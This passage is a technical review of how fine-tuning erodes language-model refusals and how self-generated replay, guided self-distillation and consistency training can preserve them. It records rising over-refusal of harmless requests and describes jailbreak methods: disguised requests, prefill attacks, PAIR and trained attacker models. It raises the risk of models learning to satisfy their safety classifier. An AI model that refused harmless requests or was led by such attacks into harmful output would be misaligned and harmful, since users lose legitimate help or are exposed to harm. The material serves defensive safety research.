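A multiple-choice test can miss substantial damage because it only checks which of a few fixed answers the model ranks highest. If the probability of the right answer falls from 70% to 40%, the model still gets the question right as long as every other answer is below 40%. A model has more chances to fail when it has to write the answer itself. If it makes a fatal mistake on 0.1% of tokens, it completes a 200-token program correctly 82% of the time, but at 0.5% it succeeds only 37% of the time.

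Guo and colleagues measured general ability with multiple-choice tests, so their results may exaggerate how far the loss was limited to safety. In the earlier experiment with GSM8K's original answers, for example, the helpfulness of Llama 2's written responses fell more than its safety did, while its multiple-choice scores barely changed.

The individual scores in Joshi and colleagues' study show that the type of test explains only part of the difference. The table gives changes in percentage points for the runs with the best combined score for learning and retention. WildJailbreak uses disguised requests, and WildGuardTest measures refusal of harmful prompts.

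| Qwen 2.5 model, task and method | Multiple-choice average | Instruction following | Code | Math | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, chemistry, SFT | −0.4 | −9.0 | +5.8 | −2.1 | −3.6 | −2.1 |
| 7B, chemistry, SDFT | −0.2 | −15.6 | +2.1 | −2.1 | −8.1 | −4.3 |
| 7B, tool use, SFT | −1.4 | −7.4 | −1.6 | −2.9 | −3.9 | −3.5 |
| 7B, tool use, SDFT | 0.0 | −12.7 | +3.7 | −1.3 | −5.8 | −2.9 |
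| 7B, law, SFT | −2.4 | −22.9 | −14.7 | −19.4 | −10.9 | −12.0 |
| 7B, law, SDFT | −0.5 | −23.3 | −5.0 | −2.3 | −9.8 | −6.3 |
| 14B, chemistry, SFT | −1.1 | −4.4 | +8.2 | −1.1 | −7.9 | −2.0 |
| 14B, chemistry, SDFT | −0.5 | −13.6 | +7.3 | −1.7 | −13.8 | −4.3 |
| 14B, tool use, SFT | −1.1 | −3.7 | +3.5 | −2.2 | −6.2 | −1.7 |
| 14B, tool use, SDFT | −0.7 | −3.7 | +1.8 | −1.1 | −9.6 | −2.2 |
| 14B, law, SFT | −2.2 | −2.2 | +7.0 | −19.6 | −17.7 | −6.4 |
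| 14B, law, SDFT | −0.7 | −6.7 | +7.8 | −4.0 | −16.1 | −5.0 |

In the 7B model, instruction following fell further than either safety score in all six runs, so safety was not the most fragile behavior. In the 14B model, the WildJailbreak score fell further than instruction following in all six runs and fell the most of any test in five, while code improved in all six. All of these tests require written responses, so the difference between written and multiple-choice tests cannot explain why the 14B model became less resistant to disguised requests but no worse at programming. Refusals on WildGuardTest fell much less.

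The 7B results also look different as proportions. The model's WildJailbreak score fell by 10.9 points, about half of its starting 21.5%. Its instruction-following score fell by more points, from 73.3% to 50.4%, but this was less than a third of its starting score.

SDFT, which trains on on-policy samples, did not consistently preserve safety better than SFT. It lost more safety than SFT in seven of the eight comparisons for chemistry and tool use, but less in all four for law. Both methods used the same learning rate and batch size in the 7B chemistry runs, so a difference in those settings can't explain the results there.

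Joshi and colleagues also found strong correlations between most of the score changes, so settings that damaged one ability usually damaged others. This suggests a common cause but does not show that the losses were equal, because the correlation would be perfect even if refusals always fell three times as far as code scores. Combining runs with very low and very high learning rates tends to strengthen correlations.

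*Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) offers more direct evidence that the losses in safety and capability share a cause. It describes a repair that removes what appears to be random noise from the changes fine-tuning makes to a model. The researchers chose the strength of the repair using capability tests alone. Fine-tuning had also made a Llama model's unsafe responses more harmful, and the repair undid much of that increase.

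### A refusal is not the same as a safe response

Whether safety appears to fall can also depend on the judge. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 unsafe requests. They used two automated judges. Llama Guard checks whether a response is harmful, while SORRY-Bench's judge checks whether it fulfills the request.

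After training on Alpaca, the models generally fulfilled more requests than they answered harmfully, because some answers engaged with the request but contained nothing dangerous. As training continued, the smallest model fulfilled more requests, but its responses became less harmful. A researcher using only one judge could therefore conclude that safety had declined or improved, depending on whether that judge measured fulfillment or harmfulness.

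A loss of capability can distort these measures too. After training on ARC, which requires one-letter answers to science questions, the Qwen models often answered unsafe requests with a single letter. Llama Guard classified many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. For the runs with the best ARC accuracy, its harmfulness score rose from 27.0% to 48.7% in the 4B model and from 6.8% to 35.8% in the 8B model. A judge that checked whether answers gave useful help with the harmful request would presumably classify the same letters as safe.

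An incapable model can look safe. Zhang and colleagues compared a pretrained-only Llama 3 8B with a version trained on stock refusals. Llama Guard classified 92.5% of the pretrained model's responses as unsafe, compared with 44.6% of the refusal-trained model's. But on StrongREJECT, which scores how specific and convincing harmful answers are, the pretrained model appeared slightly safer, scoring 0.261 against 0.290. Another automated judge classified 224 of the pretrained model's 520 responses as refusing, deflecting or otherwise failing to provide what was requested. The earlier results for pretrained-only models are hard to interpret for the same reason.

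The refusal rate on harmful requests does not show whether a model also refuses more safe ones. In one model described in *Spectral Unforgetting*, refusals of harmful requests reached 100% after fine-tuning, but refusals of safe requests also rose, from 2.8% to 15.6%. Results also depend on which harmful requests are tested. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama 8B on GSM8K, it became safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of more plainly harmful requests.

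They recommend measuring the coherence of responses along with their safety, and choosing training settings by performance on a real task. This makes it easier to tell whether a model has become more dangerous, more capable or simply incoherent.

### Lost or no longer elicited

A model that stops refusing may still have most of what it needs to refuse. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that accuracy at a single point in training doesn't show whether knowledge has been erased or hidden.

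Brief retraining can help distinguish a lost ability from a drop in measured performance. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% during the first 150 steps of training on a new one. After retraining on half of the old task's data, copies of the model from those first 150 steps returned to nearly 100% accuracy, and copies from the end of training returned to 96%.

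Refusals can return with much less training. Guo and colleagues needed ten safety examples to eliminate unsafe responses after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 after training on 5,000. In *Safety at One Shot* (2026), a single safety example worked even after training on 500 harmful ones. In one case, harmful training had raised the success rate of harmful requests from 1.5% to 98.5%, and the single example reduced it to zero.

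A damaged chat model needed only 10 to 50 examples to recover, which suggests that something from its earlier safety training survived. Models learn stock responses quickly, so it could also have learned to refuse again from scratch. But when Zhang and colleagues trained a pretrained-only Llama model on 1,000 harmful requests with stock refusals, mixed with harmless data, it refused only 60.6% of harmful requests. The training methods and tests differed too much for an exact comparison.

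Guo and colleagues found support for this in the model's internal activity. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, refusal words still gained strength in the later layers, but compliance words gained more. Forcing responses to begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut unsafe responses from 59.6% to 2.1% in one model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another.

The paper also reports that replacing the final layer's activity with that of the original model restored 96.9% of the model's preference for refusing. It presents this as evidence that the final layer causes the failure. But the model does almost no further computation after the final layer, so this replacement would restore most of the original response even if the damage were in an earlier layer.

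Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, argue that fine-tuning damages the internal structure behind refusals. They found that after they trained Llama 3.1 8B on ten harmful examples, harmful prompts activated this structure less and the structure itself shifted. They conclude that general forgetting does not adequately explain this. However, training a model to comply with harmful requests directly opposes refusal, so the result may not apply to harmless data. It would also help to know whether the structures behind other abilities shift as much.

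Training can hide capabilities as well as safety behavior without erasing them, since math scores that fell after training on other models' text usually recovered quickly too. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, safety recovered while MMLU scores stayed low, but the recovery examples taught refusals, not general knowledge. Hidden refusals don't protect people who use the model before the refusals are restored.

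### What a fair test would require

None of these studies compares refusals with capabilities that are equally rare and that the model learned from an equal amount of training. A fair test could start with an instruction-tuned model and teach it four new behaviors at the same stage:

- refusing one kind of harmful request that it currently fulfills,
- refusing a harmless kind of request, such as questions about chess,
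- answering questions about birds with the same unrelated sentence every time,
- translating sentences into a small invented language.

The researchers would train the model on the same number of examples of each behavior, with about the same number of tokens, until it produced each one 95% of the time. They would then fine-tune copies of the model on everyday questions that call for none of the four behaviors. Some copies would learn from the model's own answers and others from outside answers to the same questions, with the same range of learning rates.

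If all four behaviors weakened at about the same rate, late training on little data would be enough to explain it. If both kinds of refusal weakened faster than the other two behaviors, fine-tuning would seem to work against refusing in general. But if the stock sentence weakened about as fast as the refusals, that would suggest uniform wording was the cause instead. The evidence that safety is especially fragile would be strongest if refusals of harmful requests weakened much faster than refusals of chess questions.

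All the tests would require written responses. The researchers would sample several responses per prompt and repeat the training with different random seeds, since safety scores can vary widely between seeds. They would check separately whether each response is a refusal, whether it causes harm and whether it makes sense. They could compare declines in log-odds as well as percentage points, because the same number of points can represent different amounts of change. A fall from 95% to 90% lowers the log-odds by 0.75, while a fall from 60% to 55% lowers them by 0.20.

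To distinguish lost behavior from hidden behavior, the researchers would give each fine-tuned copy ten examples of each behavior. They would give the same examples to the original model, which never learned the four behaviors. Any advantage the fine-tuned copies had over the original model would show how much of the earlier training had survived.

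## How can self-generated data be used to keep refusals?

Since a few safety examples can restore lost refusals, developers may be able to prevent the loss by including such examples from the start. Researchers call adding data that represents old behavior to new training *replay*. A language model can write the replay data itself, so developers do not need the original training data.

### Replaying the model's own text

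Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained models on a combined loss:

L_total = L_new + λ · L_replay.

L_new is the ordinary next-token loss on the new task, L_replay is a loss on the replay text, and λ sets how much the replay text counts. For L_replay, the researchers tried using either the same next-token loss or the KL divergence between the next-token distributions of a frozen copy of the original model and the model being trained, at each position.

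On text that the frozen copy wrote, the KL penalty and next-token training have the same average gradient, but next-token training is noisier. Suppose the frozen copy and the trained model both give a token a probability of 0.2. Next-token training pushes the token's logit up by 0.8 when the token appears in the sample and down by 0.2 when it doesn't, and these pushes cancel out only on average. The KL penalty doesn't push the logit, because the two probabilities are equal. If the trained model's probability drifts to 0.1, the KL penalty pushes the logit up by 0.1 every time, while next-token training pushes it up by 0.9 a fifth of the time and down by 0.1 otherwise.

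In one experiment, researchers pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on general web text and then trained it on math. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting, and the model's own samples worked as well as real pretraining data. Next-token replay was only slightly worse.

They then taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. To get replay text, they gave the model only the token that marks the start of a text, and it wrote documents such as a medical abstract, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program. A KL penalty on these samples almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of knowledge and science. The penalty worked equally well on another model's pretraining data, but next-token training on that data caused more forgetting than using no replay.

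This does not show that replay keeps refusals, because Marek and colleagues did not measure safety and all three tests were multiple-choice. The samples also resemble pretraining documents, which contain no user requests or assistant replies. Developers teach refusals in conversations, so a penalty on documents can protect refusals only indirectly, through shared weights.

Replay also requires the model to have spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained a tiny model on so much text that it had little capacity left, and it could not improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, even with replay. Most of their models had fewer than 50 million parameters.

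### Choosing the prompts

Developers who want to replay refusals have to supply harmful prompts, because everyday prompts produce almost no refusals. They also cannot count on a chat model to write these prompts. Post-training usually applies the loss only to the assistant's replies, so the model may be bad at writing user messages.

They also need harmless prompts that look harmful, such as the question about how to kill a Linux process, to limit mistaken refusals. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested DirectRefusal, which teaches reasoning models to refuse harmful prompts after a fixed line of reasoning. It raised Qwen3-0.6B's refusal rate on harmless XSTest questions from 5.2% to 83.6%.

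Plain replay can only preserve what the model already does. If the model refuses a disguised request 10% of the time, training on its own samples will reinforce complying the other 90% of the time. Developers who want a higher refusal rate need refusals that the model would rarely write on its own.

### Refusals written under a steering instruction

ThinkSafe gets these refusals by changing the prompt:

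1. A frozen copy of the model receives each harmful prompt with an added instruction, which states that the prompt is harmful and tells the model to refuse.
2. The same copy answers harmless prompts without any added instruction.
3. A separate safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, discards unsafe responses.
4. The model trains on the remaining responses with ordinary SFT. The steering instruction no longer appears in the prompts.

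Lee and colleagues prove that, among all distributions containing only responses the classifier accepts, the model's own accepted responses are closest to its original policy. The result has the same form as the one for correct answers in *RL's Razor*. But the steering instruction changes the proportions of different safe responses. If a model's safe responses were split evenly between short refusals and explanations, and the instruction made the split 90/10, the divergence would increase by about 0.37. The theorem is therefore a reason to prefer self-generated refusals over another model's only when this distortion is small enough.

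The researchers tested seven reasoning models. In this table, safety error is the average of the harmful-response rates on three tests and the rate of refusing harmless XSTest questions. Reasoning is the average score on four math and science tests. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Safety error before | After ThinkSafe | Reasoning before | After ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2 | 29.7 | 45.0 | 44.0 |
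| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.3 | 17.4 | 64.9 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6 | 5.1 | 74.5 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6 | 4.5 | 76.1 | 78.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 50.2 | 42.2 | 53.8 | 57.3 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 43.7 | 29.5 | 69.2 | 69.6 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 39.1 | 19.1 | 67.7 | 67.6 |

All seven models became safer, and none lost more than a point on reasoning. Training on another model's safety data can harm reasoning more. Training Qwen3-1.7B on steered responses from the similarly sized R1-Distill-1.5B lowered its reasoning score by 22.6 points. A method that trains on a larger model's safety reasoning made R1-Distill-8B safer than ThinkSafe did, with an error of 13.6%, but lowered its reasoning score by about three points.

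Steering seems to be essential, but the comparison without it used an unusually strict filter. The model answered each prompt five times, and the researchers kept the prompt only if all five responses were safe. Qwen3-8B's safety error then rose slightly, to 21.3%. This filter keeps 59% of prompts that the model answers safely 90% of the time, but only 0.2% of those it answers safely 30% of the time. Keeping any prompt with at least one safe response would have retained 83% of the second group, so the test does not show how well a more lenient filter would work.

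ThinkSafe generates its data once, so the data becomes off-policy as soon as training begins. For Qwen3-0.6B, Lee and colleagues compared it with two on-policy methods:

| Method | Hours | Safety error | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkSafe | 3.1 | 29.7 | 44.0 |
| ThinkSafe with a KL penalty on harmless prompts | 3.5 | 26.4 | 45.5 |
| GRPO with a safety reward | 21.3 | 37.0 | 45.7 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 37.2 | 28.9 | 45.7 |

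The KL penalty is a form of replay. Training on the stored data with this penalty gave the lowest safety error and almost the same reasoning score as the on-policy methods, and it took much less time.

Llama Guard both filtered the training data and graded most of the safety tests, so the models could have learned to satisfy that classifier. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked this for Qwen3-8B in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*. ThinkSafe's safety error was 5.3% when GPT-6 graded the responses and 4.9% when people did, close to the original 4.5%.

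### Scoring the model's own responses

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called OPSA. It works like the self-distillation method SDFT, but the teacher is a frozen copy of the model that is given safety guidance instead of a demonstration. The model being trained answers each prompt without the guidance, and the teacher scores the answer token by token. The guidance is an instruction to refuse if the prompt is harmful and to help if it is harmless.

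Refusals depend heavily on their first few tokens, so scoring individual tokens suits them. Across 500 Qwen3-0.6B responses to harmful prompts, the guided and unguided models differed most in the first ten tokens. OPSA's updates are largest where the two models differ, whereas ordinary SFT gives these early tokens no extra weight.

The method fails if the guidance doesn't make the teacher safer. To choose the guidance, Fu and colleagues calculate the *teacher flip rate*, the share of harmful prompts for which an instruction turns the frozen model's response from unsafe to safe. If a model answers 60 of 100 harmful prompts unsafely and an instruction makes 45 of those responses safe, the flip rate is 45%. It cannot exceed 60% for this model, so a low flip rate may just mean the model was already fairly safe.

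They tested three instructions on each of three models, and higher flip rates always led to fewer harmful responses after training. With only three instructions, a perfect ranking would occur by chance one time in six for any one model. The researchers' detailed results contradict their statement that refusals of harmless requests did not increase with the flip rate. On WildBenign, a set of harmless requests, Qwen3-0.6B refused 0.3% after training with the weakest instruction and 23.5% with the strongest. The flip rate counts only harmful prompts, so it does not measure refusals of harmless ones.

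In the main comparison, ThinkSafe and OPSA used prompts from the same collection and updated all the model's weights. The safety score is 100 minus the average of three harmful-response rates and two rates of refusing harmless requests, so higher is better. Reasoning here also includes coding.

| Model | Safety: before | ThinkSafe | OPSA | Reasoning: before | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
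| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.8 | 82.7 | 88.2 | 51.7 | 44.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.4 | 89.9 | 92.9 | 71.4 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.3 | 96.1 | 96.4 | 84.0 | 83.3 | 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 55.8 | 69.2 | 78.1 | 61.2 | 57.6 | 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 67.0 | 90.8 | 93.1 | 73.0 | 71.1 | 71.8 |

OPSA's lead over ThinkSafe in safety score was largest on the two smallest models, at 5.49 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 8.85 on R1-Distill-1.5B. Its reasoning scores on those models were also higher than ThinkSafe's, by 3.66 and 3.33 points, but still slightly lower than the models' scores before safety training.

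The combined safety score can hide excessive caution. Qwen3-1.7B refused none of the WildBenign requests at first, 7.6% after ThinkSafe and 20.8% after OPSA. The comparison does not isolate the effect of on-policy samples either, because OPSA also trains on full token distributions and gives the teacher an instruction for harmless prompts.

OPSA protected models best against attacks that force a response to begin with harmful text. On R1-Distill-1.5B, these attacks succeeded 14.3% of the time after ThinkSafe and 3.6% after OPSA. Against PAIR, an attack that keeps rewriting a prompt based on the model's responses, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models.

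A guided teacher is less useful once an unsafe answer is well under way. In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measure this with the *teacher rescue rate*, the share of responses that are safe when the model being trained writes the start and the guided teacher finishes. Early in training, the rate fell steeply as the model wrote more of the response. They therefore trained only on the first 128 tokens until the teacher could rescue at least 75% of longer responses, then raised the limit to 1,024 tokens at step 50.

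They also trained only on tokens where the teacher's preferred next word suggested a change in the safety decision, such as "check" instead of "make". For Qwen3-1.7B, this left about seven tokens per response, compared with about 800 for OPSA. The model responded safely to 91.2% of harmful prompts and scored 61.7% on reasoning, compared with 88.7% and 59.9% with OPSA. But on a 7B DeepSeek model, refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.4% to 14.6%, slightly more than with OPSA.

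### Learning to refuse disguised requests

If a simpler version of the prompt already makes the teacher refuse, the teacher does not need a steering instruction. *Consistency training* uses this to teach a model to respond to a disguised request as it would to a plain one. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner et al., 2025) did this with stored responses. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto et al., 2026) developed an on-policy version.

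Suppose a model refuses to write a phishing script but agrees when the user says it is for a film. In on-policy consistency training, the model answers the film version of the request, and a frozen copy of the model, given only the plain request, scores each token of that answer. Training makes the model's answer more like the one the copy would give, which is a refusal.

Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests and disguised versions of them, then tested the models on 100 others. Before training, the disguised requests succeeded 32% to 38% of the time. After training, they succeeded at most 1% of the time with the on-policy method and at most 4% with SFT on stored refusals.

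The gap was larger when the researchers trained a separate attacker model against each defended model. On the two Qwen models, these attackers succeeded on 0% and 1% of requests after on-policy training, compared with about 12% and 4% after SFT. The overall attack success rate after SFT is uncertain because the paper's abstract implies an average of 13%, while its results section gives 5%.

SFT also did far more damage than on-policy training to the third model, gpt-oss-20b. After SFT, the model's accuracy fell below 10% on all three capability tests, so its strong safety score may partly reflect lost ability.

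The same approach can teach safe behavior other than refusal. For example, a parent asks for a snack with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old. The teacher's prompt warns that children this young should not eat them uncut, and the model being trained learns to mention the danger without seeing the warning. But this training also made Llama-3.1-8B refuse some requests unnecessarily. As with the other methods, the teacher is a frozen copy of the model, so it can only teach what the model already does under a better prompt.

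### When responses become short and overcautious

Giving the teacher safety guidance can make the trained model less helpful as well as safer. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a constitution, a set of written safety principles, and trained Qwen3-VL-4B, which handles images as well as text. Its safety score on one benchmark rose from 68.6% to 99.5%. But on another benchmark, judges preferred its responses to the original model's for helpfulness only 25% of the time, where 50% would mean no change.

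The responses became shorter, less varied, and more reliant on stock refusals. When a user asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the methods and explained why many experts consider them abusive. The trained model began by declining to help. Self-distillation shortened math reasoning in a similar way, but here the model wasn't copying a solution, since its responses shared few words with the constitution.

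Wen and colleagues found that the guided teacher was already brief and cautious, and they argue that reverse KL strengthened this tendency. In their mathematical explanation, they assume that moving toward safety also moves the model away from expressive answers, so the explanation does not independently establish the cause. In Fu and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-0.6B, the model refused 10.3% of harmless requests with forward KL and 8.5% with reverse KL. Switching to forward KL may therefore not prevent overcaution.

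Wen and colleagues' remedy, COPSD, first trains the teacher to keep its normal style while it can see the constitution. The training data combines the original model's own answers with safe answers from stronger models, which the original model rewrites in its own words. Judges preferred the responses of a model distilled from this teacher to the original model's 78% of the time for safety and 81% for helpfulness. Some of this improvement may come from the stronger models' answers. Leaving out the original model's own answers weakened other abilities, lowering the score on a visual math test from 72.7% to 64.6%.

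### When every response gets the same score

Reinforcement learning on harmful prompts can also preserve refusals, but GRPO learns only from differences between responses to the same prompt. The advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε),

where rᵢ is its reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If all eight responses are unsafe and receive a reward of 0, every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight are safe and receive a reward of 1.

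If the model responds safely with probability p, a group of G responses contains both kinds with probability

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ.

For groups of eight, this gives:

| Chance of a safe response | Chance that the group is mixed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 95% | 34% |
| 99% | 8% |

When Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran GRPO on harmful prompts with a safety reward of 0 or 1, half of the groups contained only unsafe responses, so the model had no safe answers to learn from on those prompts.

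If a model almost always refuses a prompt, the missing signal does little harm, because mixed groups become more common as soon as the model starts refusing less often. GRPO could therefore help maintain existing refusals if the training includes harmful prompts. It is much less suited to teaching refusals that the model almost never produces.

Many GRPO runs also include an entropy bonus, which rewards varied responses. If the model can sample only unsafe responses, the bonus makes those responses more varied without making the model safer. The researchers observed this on difficult prompts, where unsafe responses remained common and became more diverse. Their proof assumes that the model can't sample a safe response. If it could occasionally sample a refusal, more varied sampling could make refusals more common, as a high temperature does.

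Chen, Zhang and colleagues added SFT on safe answers from the ThinkSafe data to supply the missing signal. They also paired high- and low-scoring responses to the same prompt and trained only on the pairs that differed most. They rewarded helpfulness on harmless prompts and applied a KL penalty only to those prompts. Qwen3-8B's safety error fell to 1.9%, compared with 15.5% for ordinary GRPO and 4.5% for ThinkSafe. Adding the safe answers raised the share of safe responses during training from 24% to 50%. The changes for harmless prompts then cut mistaken refusals from 14.4% to 1.2%.

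GRPO sometimes does better. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, it raised Qwen3-1.7B's rate of safe responses from 54.4% to 83.7%, more than ThinkSafe did. The amount of missing signal depends on the starting model, the prompts and the reward.

### Tracking refusals during self-training

Developers need a baseline before self-training starts. They can sample several responses to each prompt in a fixed test set of plainly harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, none of which appear in the training data. They should record a separate refusal rate for each group, because the average can rise even as the model stops refusing disguised requests. The baseline should also include written capability tests. If the training data is meant to contain refusals, developers can count how many remain in each category of harm after filtering, since a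 strict filter may remove the prompts the model needs to practice on.

During training, developers can repeat the refusal tests every few updates and at the end of every round. They should compare each result with the original model's, because a loss of one percentage point per round looks minor but adds up to ten points over ten rounds. The test also needs enough responses to detect small losses. With 100 independent responses, a refusal rate near 95% has a standard error of about two points, so a one-point loss would be hard to distinguish from random variation. With 2,000, the standard error is about half a point.

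Some warning signs are easier to track. The probability that a response opens with a refusal takes little computation to measure, though it is a poor guide for models that reason before they answer. Wen and colleagues saw response length fall sharply during self-distillation and entropy decline steadily during GRPO, so both are worth recording. Developers who use GRPO can also count the groups in which every response is unsafe, and those who use a guided teacher can check its rescue rate.

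After training, developers should test whether any of several attacks works on a given request, as well as how often attacks work on average. After OPSA, human-written jailbreaks succeeded against Qwen3-8B in 0.7% of attempts, but 61.6% of the harmful requests had at least one jailbreak that worked. The second figure better reflects the risk from a person who can keep trying. The tests should use a different judge from the one that filtered the data, and people should read some of the responses to check whether they are useful as well as safe.

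### Many rounds and larger models

Most of these methods make a model safer in a separate stage of training. None of the studies added self-generated refusals to a training loop that rewards math or coding, so they do not show whether this would have prevented the decline in Absolute-Zero.

With repeated rounds, developers would also have to choose a teacher. If each round's model became the next round's teacher, excessive caution could build up in the same way as lost refusals. A frozen teacher avoids this, but the model can surpass it. By step 200 in one of Liu and colleagues' runs, responses that the trained model began and the teacher finished were safe more often than the teacher's own. Lee and colleagues leave repeated self-training to future work, and Fu and colleagues leave the use of a teacher that is updated along with the student.

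The largest model in any of these experiments had 32 billion parameters, and most had 8 billion or fewer. Larger models may be better at recognizing disguised harm under a steering instruction, which would make them better teachers, but their initial refusal rates and remaining weaknesses may also be quite different. The tests mostly used single requests, whereas SEAgent lost its refusals while operating a computer over many steps. An agent can do harm through a series of actions that each look harmless, and a classifier that checks one response at a time could accept all of them as training data.
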